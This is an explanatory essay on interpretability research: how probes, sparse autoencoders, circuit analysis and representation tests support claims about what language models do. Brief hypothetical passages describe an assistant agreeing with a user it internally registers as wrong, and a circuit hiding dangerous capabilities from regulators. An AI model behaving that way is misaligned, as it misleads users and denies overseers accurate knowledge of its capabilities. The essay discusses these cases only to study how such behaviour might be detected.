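# Conceptual Choices Behind Interpretability Claims About AI Models

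## How researchers get from activations to claims about what a model does

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model as it turns an input into an output. These models are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using numbers called weights. Developers design the training process that sets the weights, but nobody writes the steps the model follows to answer a question or complete a sentence. Researchers describe what they find in ordinary words, reporting that a model "represents" the language a user writes in, "knows" that a statement is false or "plans" the rhyme at the end of a line. Each claim depends on measurements and also on decisions about what these words mean, which the measurements don't determine.

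Recording what happens inside a network is easier than working out from those recordings what the model is doing. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a network. They argue that a theory is hard to develop because networks are complex, not because their internals are hidden.

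### The basic methods

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it does this. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After layer n, the stream holds h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₙ + mₙ), where h₀ encodes the input and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer i. In GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, this total is a list of 768 numbers per token.

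A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and many interpretability methods look for directions in that space. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average a model's activations over requests it refuses and subtract the average over requests it answers. They then gauge refusal by how far a new activation lies along that direction. The assumption that models encode properties as straight directions has counterexamples, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

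A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that later layers use it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting accidental patterns in the data. One guard against this is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's.

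Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for explanation. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A person or another AI model then looks at the texts that activate an item most strongly and gives the item a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". The word "feature" can mean either the dictionary item or the property the label describes, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content, respectively.

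Probes and autoencoders read activations without changing them. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. They can remove a direction from the activation. If w is a probe's direction, then h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w is the activation h without its component along w. They can also add a direction, which is called steering, or swap in an activation from a run on a different input, which is called patching. For example, they might replace one attention head's output on a sentence about Mary with its output on a sentence about Alice. A change in the model's output is evidence that the activation matters, but the absence of a change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere in the model.

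With enough interventions, researchers can propose a circuit, a part of the network that they say carries out a given behaviour. A small example is the pair of attention heads behind induction. When a text contains the sequence A B, the first head marks B as "the token after A". If A appears again, the second head uses that mark to raise the score of B as the next token.

### A worked case: Mary, John and the drink

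The best-known circuit in a language model comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose this task because a person can write down a procedure that solves it: list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To study how GPT-2 small does the task, they generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

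Their main measure was the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores the model gives "Mary" and "John" as the next word. Across 100,000 sentences, the gap averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name. The success rate depends on how success is defined. The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the model in its own run.

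To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They built a second set of sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer, and patched activations from these into the originals along one path at a time. A path mattered if patching it made the logit difference fall sharply. Three heads late in the network had a strong direct effect. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the researchers gave them a name, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called them Name Mover Heads.

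One step further back, *Interpretability in the Wild* identifies four heads that make the Name Movers attend less to "John". It calls them S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject of the sentence). Their signal carries partly the name itself and, to a greater extent, the position where the name first appeared. They rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John", some directly and some through induction. This closely matches the three-step procedure. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes, though another version of the paper's abstract gives 28.

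Some of what they found doesn't fit the tidy procedure. Two heads make the correct answer less likely. When the researchers knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying. These Backup Name Mover Heads are among the 26.

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. The circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, recovering 87% of its performance. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful, so they added a stricter test. This test, completeness, checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are deleted from both. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the worst deletions, the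 two scores differed by as much as 3.09, most of the model's original score. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task without them.

The account did correctly predict one kind of error. If the model works by striking out repeated names, it should make more mistakes when a sentence also repeats "Mary". It then ranks "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra name is another "John". Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit. Although this is an unusually well-tested piece of interpretability research, the statement "GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by removing duplicates" still meets some standards of explanation and fails others.

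### The ladder of claims

Claims about what happens inside a model vary in strength. The weakest is that researchers can decode a property from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses that information to produce its output. An even stronger claim is that the model represents the property, and the strongest is that it knows the property or plans with it.

The ladder combines two literatures. The best support for the lower rungs is *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper that matches claims to evidence. It argues that observation establishes associations between internal components and behaviour, while interventions support claims about how an edit affects a measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. It also argues that claims about what the model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention nobody ran remain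 largely unverifiable. The upper rungs come from philosophy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues take a representation to be an internal component whose function is to encode something about the world outside the system. For belief, they cite the requirement that the system use the state in ways that suit the state's content.

A hypothetical example shows how the same result can be reported as a claim at any level. Suppose a team records activations at one middle layer of a chat assistant as it processes 2,000 messages, half of which contain a factual mistake by the user. A linear probe distinguishes the two halves with 94% accuracy on messages it was not trained on, while a probe trained on random labels reaches 51%. The team could report this result in at least four ways.

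| Rung | The sentence in the report | What the 94% leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | "User error is linearly decodable at this layer." | Whether the result holds for other kinds of message |
| Used | "The assistant uses information about user error." | Whether its replies change when the team removes the probe's direction |
| Represented | "The assistant represents user error." | Whether the direction stands for error or for something that goes along with it, such as an unusual topic |
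| Known | "The assistant knows when the user is wrong." | Whether the state does enough of the work of a belief to deserve the name |

News reports would pick up the last sentence. If the assistant goes on to agree with the mistaken user, saying that it "knows" the user is wrong implies something close to a lie, not just a failure to correct the user. The team could go further, without running any new experiments, and write that the assistant "plans" to let the mistake pass.

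Moving from the first rung to the second mostly takes more laboratory work. On higher rungs, experiments still help, but researchers also have to decide what a word like "knows" requires. Two teams could agree on every probe score and intervention result and still disagree about whether a model "knows" something, because one requires only that the internal state guide the reply, while the other also requires that it persist when the prompt is rephrased and feed into other inferences.

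Some published work makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. For example, Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell that decoded the truth of statements from a model's activations but was titled "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Researchers are also still discussing the gap between decoding information from activations and showing that it affects what the model does. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes an evidence standard for mechanistic claims and cites two papers from September 2026, "Decodability is not causality" and "When decodability is not enough".

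### Three kinds of choice

A conceptual choice is a decision about what a word in a claim means, or what would satisfy it, that the data alone do not settle. For example, earlier researchers labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Someone who reserves the label for heads that nearly always behave this way will reject it here, but it may still suit someone who only wants to describe the head's part in one task. A larger sample would make the 42% figure more precise but would not resolve this disagreement.

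Technical choices are decisions about how to measure something, and researchers share standards for judging which option is better. When Wang and colleagues knocked out an attention head, they could have set its output to zero or replaced it with an average. They chose the average because zero is an arbitrary value, later parts of the network may rely on the output's usual level, and zeroing gave noisy results. A colleague who preferred zero would have to answer those points, and both sides would agree on what counts as a good answer.

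Real decisions often mix technical and conceptual choices. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about which name is correct but keeps the information that a name should come next. Their circuit therefore explains how the model picks Mary over John, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. Whether that prediction is part of "the task" is a conceptual question raised by the technical choice of what to average over.

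A normative choice is a decision about what is good, permissible or worth its drawbacks. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and a third holds back a diagnosis and sends a user with chest pain to emergency care. An interpretability tool might label all three "deceptive". Measuring the circuits cannot determine which of them a developer should remove, because that depends on who has a right to the information and what harm follows from withholding it.

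### Why AI research agents make this pressing

Until recently, human researchers made all of these choices, sometimes without noticing. Now AI research agents, which design, run and report experiments, are starting to make some of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) specifies how to build an agent that takes a research question and returns a complete report with methods, results and conclusions. Agents already work roughly like this. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, with human help only on logistics. Their engineering was stronger than their conclusions. The human expert's main criticism of one paper was that it generalised too far from limited experiments.

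Interpretability is one of the fields where AI agents now do some of the research. Haklay and colleagues built an agent that forms hypotheses about the attention heads in a circuit, designs its own tests and writes up what each head does. They tested it on tasks including indirect object identification. By September 2026 there was also a benchmark, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), for agents that do research with sparse autoencoders.

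These choices are easy to miss because they occur within tasks that look routine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an early stage of automation in which humans set the targets and make the overall judgements while agents carry out tasks that appear crisp. It argues that these tasks contain many judgement calls about details, which affect larger questions such as whether an experiment is valid. Deciding that a head counts as a "name mover", or that a decodable property counts as "known", is one such judgement call, and a human reading the report may see it only as a label in a results table.

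Barez and colleagues propose that in such work "humans set criteria and automation applies them". This is sensible when the criteria already exist. But nobody had decided how often the head in Pythia-160M must attend to the previous token for its published label to apply. The question came up only because the agent's experimental results did not fit that label and the human researchers checked.

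## What counts as a feature

Researchers often use the word "feature" but have not agreed on what qualifies as one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) considers three definitions and finds problems with each.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Under it, "cat" and "car" are features, but so is "cat plus car", which Elhage and colleagues see as a mixture of two features. A second definition includes only properties that people can understand. It would exclude a chemical structure that chemists have not yet recognised, even if AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, relies on it. Elhage and colleagues prefer a third definition, under which a property is a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to it. Curves in an image qualify because neurons that detect them appear in many vision models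 above a certain size. Elhage and colleagues call this definition slightly circular and admit that it is unhelpful for properties researchers have only seen mixed with others in the same neuron, which is the more common case. They advise against committing to any definition too early.

All three definitions describe the content, which is a property of the input. In practice, researchers mostly search for the vehicle, which they usually assume is a direction in activation space. Each property i then has a direction Wᵢ, and an activation is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is how strongly property i is present. A network can store more properties than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They trained a tiny network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network stored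 the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Defining a feature as a direction leaves open which directions count, since a space has infinitely many and adding any two gives another. Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder to choose the directions and treat each item in its dictionary as a feature. The table applies the five definitions to one example, a model that processes descriptions of coloured shapes.

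| A feature is… | The word refers to | Is "blue square" a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | The property | Yes, and so is "blue or square but not both" |
| A property people can understand | The property | Yes, as are "blue" and "square" |
| A property a large enough network would give its own neuron | The property | Nobody knows without training larger networks |
| A direction in activation space | The internal item | Yes, because adding the "blue" and "square" directions gives another direction |
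| An item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | The internal item | It depends on how someone trained the autoencoder |

### How the training loss chooses the units

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x and computes a strength fᵢ, zero or positive, for each item in its dictionary. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of item i and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

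L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, penalizes the total strength of the active items, and λ sets its weight. Researchers also fix the length of every dᵢ at 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by rescaling the directions (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

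Suppose the model encodes "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂, each of length 1. The phrase "blue square" then produces the activation e₁ + e₂. A dictionary with separate items for e₁ and e₂ reconstructs this activation with strengths of 1 and 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one combined item, (e₁ + e₂)/√2, also of length 1, reconstructs it with a single strength of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the dictionary with the combined item has the lower loss.

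The same holds for any activation. If a dictionary rebuilds x exactly (ignoring b), the strengths must add up to at least ‖x‖, because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. A single item pointing along x reaches that minimum. With no limit on the number of items, the dictionary that minimizes total strength would therefore have a separate item for every direction in which an activation points, which would be a list of the data with no analysis.

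In practice, the dictionary is too small to give every combination of features its own item. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six items can cover every coloured shape by giving each colour and each shape its own item. One with nine items can give every combination its own item and use only one at a time. TopK autoencoders, a newer type, have no L1 penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input. Combining features still benefits them, because a "blue square" item takes up one of the k places instead of two.

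There is a good argument for some kind of sparsity, since most properties are absent from most texts. But this doesn't settle whether a blue square has one property or two. Someone studying how a model recombines colours and shapes it has seen before would want separate features for "blue" and "square", while someone who only wants to detect mentions of blue squares could prefer a single combined feature. The choice of sparsity penalty is therefore partly a conceptual choice about what a unit is.

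### Larger dictionaries, different features

Researchers noticed early on that a larger dictionary can split one item into several, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues in which a small dictionary had one item for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders can find canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, all for the same layer of GPT-2 small, and added items from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. An added item that reduced the reconstruction error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increased the error carried information the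 smaller dictionary already covered.

Of the 1,536 items in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary with 768 items, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The error also fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, with no sign of a size at which the list would be complete.

To see whether items could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 items in one of the larger dictionaries. The second autoencoder had 2,304 items and used about four to rebuild each direction. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an item's parts, a language model picked the right item from five options 73% of the time, compared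 with 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that many items are not atomic. It is weaker evidence that the parts are more basic, because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions and its results also depend on the choice of dictionary size.

### Same data, different features

Researchers choose a dictionary's size deliberately, but the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights is arbitrary, so findings shouldn't depend on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, with 32,768 items each, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired each item in one dictionary with an item in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted an item as shared if its direction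 and the weights that detect it both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles).

Only 42% of the items were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another dictionary was almost unrelated to it.

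*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported, based on two seeds, that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty, and they also found more overlap between seeds under those conditions.

In the largest study of random seeds so far, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 items. On average, an item from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. About half of the items reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Items matched more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the dictionaries were smaller, the activations came from a different part of a different model, and the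 main rule for a match compared only the items' directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable and unstable items. They found that removing stable items harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable items also responded more often to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable items.

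Both studies used a similarity threshold of 0.7. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the number of items that counted as stable fell for every type of autoencoder they tried. More data can't show how similar two items must be to count as the same feature, so the claim that "half of the features are stable" also depends on a conceptual choice.

### Features with more than one dimension

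Some of the instability may come from looking for single directions where the model uses something larger. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned largely the same subspace, a lower-dimensional space within the activation space. Similarly, two people can draw different axes on the same map.

To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Items for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the autoencoders still picked up traces of the plane itself. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable item in a real model.

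There is also a natural example in "Not all language model features are linear", a 2024 paper by Engels and colleagues that Leask and colleagues cite. It found that a cluster of GPT-2 dictionary items together arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single direction can't preserve this pattern, because placing the days along a line would separate the last day from the first. The model has several weekday features if a feature has to be a direction, but it may have just one if a feature can be a plane. In that case, two autoencoders that divide up the plane differently have still found the same feature.

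Researchers have also tried to make the dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled items from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionary was more stable and reconstructed activations about as well as before. Other recent methods tie dictionary items to typical examples in the data or force them into a fixed order.

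A dictionary can be stable across seeds without having found the right units. With the L1 penalty, 81% of items were stable and only 0.3% unstable, although the autoencoder accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar level of sparsity. The L1 penalty also favors a single item for "blue square" over separate items for "blue" and "square", and an autoencoder might well learn the combined item with every seed.

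### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Another way to test autoencoders is to train them on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. A language model described 100 items from each dictionary, then used each description to judge which words activated the item. The accuracy of these judgements is a common measure of whether an item is interpretable.

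In many settings, items from the random networks scored about as well as items from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the large ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, which left no consistent pattern to find.

The items did differ in other ways. In trained models, items from later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, which may mean they stood for something more abstract. In random networks, items from later layers still mostly responded to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve patterns already present in language, in which case an autoencoder could be describing those patterns accurately.

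Defining a feature as a property people can understand is a problem because an item can be easy to understand without reflecting anything the model has learned. An item in a random network might respond only to the word "Tuesday", but that is no evidence that the network has learned anything about Tuesdays. Stability across seeds is a better guide here. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable items collapsed, even though the items could still score well on interpretability. The two tests can also disagree in a trained model, where Paulo and Belrose found interpretable items that appeared with only one seed.

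### Is there one correct decomposition?

These results bear on an older disagreement about whether a network has a single correct set of features. If it does, a complete list would be very useful. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could go through every feature in a model and confirm, for example, that the model will never lie. Sharkey and colleagues (2025), quoted by Williams and colleagues, describe the goal as "carving neural networks at their joints".

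The most ambitious version of this idea, sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis, is that a network works entirely through directions that each stand for one understandable property. Researchers have found many directions that seem to fit, but that doesn't show that the whole network works this way. A chess program may choose a move because it searched thousands of continuations and that move scored best. It stores the score, but it needn't store anything that represents why the move is good.

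A network could also contain items that matter to its calculations but don't match any property of the text, like the counter a programmer uses to track how many times a loop has run. Researchers who label items by looking at the texts that activate them would probably miss what such an item does. Even a clear label can leave unexplained how an item recognises a property of the text. An item active on Arabic text, for example, might depend on the alphabet alone or also on grammar.

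Supporters of a single decomposition can reply that splitting and instability only show the limits of sparse autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with a correct list of 100 directions, and the autoencoders still failed to recover 20 of them individually. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and suggest looking for them with other methods. The idea of a basic unit is still in use, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a framework of "atomic interpretable units" for evaluating autoencoders.

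Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should expect a single answer. They argue that splitting, which Barez and colleagues list among the challenges and failure modes of autoencoders, is a defect only if there is one true decomposition to find. They compare networks to living things, where biologists explain the same process at several levels. A neuron's firing can help explain behaviour and can itself be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the real one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

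This is a convincing answer to splitting. A team that wants to block base64 text can use the single broad item, while a team studying how the model decodes it may need the three narrower ones. It works less well for dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, because they serve the same purposes and a researcher's goals give no reason to choose one over the other. In that case, it makes more sense to report what the runs share, such as the stable items or a common subspace.

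The pluralist view also limits what researchers can conclude when they don't find a feature. If no dictionary is complete, failing to find a feature for deception shows only that the dictionary they searched doesn't contain one. For GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 1,536 items contains a feature for "make sure", but a dictionary half that size doesn't.

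## What it takes for a model to represent something

When an item in a dictionary responds reliably to some kind of input, researchers usually also want to say that it represents something. Machine learning researchers often call any activation between input and output a "representation", and in that sense every network contains many. Cognitive scientists reserve the term for internal items that stand in for something else. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the looser use has become too broad to explain much.

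### Vehicle and content

Vehicle and content are easy to tell apart on a map, where the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Researchers writing about neural networks sometimes use "feature" for both in the same paper. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher who studies representation in minds and brains, gives examples. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues write that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles. They also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are contents. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for contents, such as the colour red, but sometimes call features directions, which are vehicles.

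Distinguishing content from vehicle helps because they raise different research questions. A researcher studying content might ask whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy things, while one studying the vehicle might ask which layer the representation is in and whether it is one neuron or a direction across many. One vehicle can also carry several contents. The same activations may carry information about whether a noun is plural and about the grammar of the whole sentence, so an experimenter who edits one can easily disturb the other.

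### What fixes the content

Suppose an activation rises whenever a picture contains a dog. Philosophers disagree about what would make it represent dogs rather than fluffy animals or four-legged shapes.

On one view, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The usual measure is mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this view explains why probes are relevant to representation, since a probe tests whether a state carries such information. The view also poses no special barrier to language models representing the world.

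Information is everywhere, so conveying it is not enough to make something a representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, but only the thermometer has the function of showing the temperature. Unlike information in this sense, a representation can also be false.

Another answer is that a model represents something by sharing its structure. A map represents a city because the relations between its marks mirror the relations between the streets. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 mirrors the order of the week in the same way. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against inferring content too quickly from such a correspondence, because it also has to play the right role in the system.

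Theories based on function or use try to specify the role a state must play in a system to represent something. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, a state represents a property when its correlation with that property helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has stabilised. Training seems to supply such a task for a neural network, but language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and it isn't obvious which objective determines the relevant task.

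Yetman thinks it is a mistake to tie representation to success. Someone who always reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate, so the map does not represent the ink.

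### Harding's tests

These theories don't specify which experiments to run. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) gives a test for each of three criteria that many of the theories share.

The information criterion requires that activations at some point in the model carry information about the property. Researchers test this by training a probe to predict the property and checking its predictions on inputs outside its training data. If Z is the property, h the activation and L the probe's expected loss, then I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L. A low loss therefore guarantees that the activation carries the information, but a high loss may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong kind of probe.

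The use criterion requires that the model use this information for its task. Researchers test this by editing the activation so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give about the same results. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the edit removes information about whether the subject is singular, the split should move towards 50–50. A switch to 99% "was" would not be evidence that the model uses information about number, even if it made the model's predictions worse.

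Misrepresentation must also be possible. To test for this, researchers take an input the model gets wrong, edit the activation towards the true value of the property and check whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an earlier language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activation wrongly indicates that "waltzes" is a verb. If that explanation is right, editing the activation to indicate a noun should make BERT rate the sentence as more grammatical. Yetman's four conditions do not require that misrepresentation be possible.

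Nobody can try every plausible probe or hold every other property fixed. Harding treats the tests as ideals that real experiments approximate to varying degrees. The threshold for calling something a representation is a conceptual choice, which Harding says depends on what researchers want to explain.

Her framework also shows what is wrong with iterative null space projection, a popular method of removing information. Researchers train a linear probe for a property, edit every activation to delete the directions the probe reads, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe works. If the model then does worse at its task, they take this as evidence that it was using the property.

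Harding has two objections to the method. First, it removes only what linear probes can find, and its inventors showed that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property afterwards. Second, it can remove too much. Directions for different properties may overlap, and some must if there are more properties than dimensions, so deleting one property can damage another. A drop in performance might come from that damage rather than from losing the deleted property. Harding still thinks the method gives coarse evidence about whether a model uses a property.

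### What the probe itself learned

Another problem is that a probe is itself a trained model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a page by John Hewitt, asks whether a successful probe has revealed something about the network or has "just learn[ed] the task itself". Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to distinguish these possibilities.

To test a part-of-speech probe, researchers assign each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appears. A probe can then succeed only by memorising the labels. If a type of probe can do this, its success on real parts of speech is little evidence about the network. Harding thinks this test narrows down which probes could plausibly stand in for the model's later layers, assuming those layers don't work by memorising labels.

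Researchers can also run the same probe on a network with random weights. A random network preserves some information about its input, and a powerful enough probe could work out the property from that information. If the probe succeeds only on the trained network, training has probably made the property easier to read. This comparison was important in the best-known experiment on whether a model represents its world.

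### Training a network on Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times.

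The network was trained only on lists of moves, such as "E3", and learned to predict a legal next move without being given the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorizing games can't explain the result.

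They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than the 26.7% or more on a random network. The error of a probe with one hidden layer fell to 1.7% late in the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one, so the probe was evidently not working out the board by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

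To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activations until the probe classified one square differently, such as black instead of white. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and wrongly included ones. The edited network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Such boards did not appear in training, so the network must have been applying something more general than memorized positions.

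### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". With these labels, a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
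|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

Algebra explains the difference. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then m = c × t is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the network stores m and t along separate directions, the colour is c = m × t. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, so it can't compute this product, but a small nonlinear probe can. The error rates are consistent with this explanation. About 47% of squares hold a disc, and a probe that detected empty squares but assigned colours at random would be wrong on about half of the occupied ones, or 23.5% of all squares.

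The new labels also made it simpler to edit the network's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is further evidence that the network uses the distinction between "mine" and "yours".

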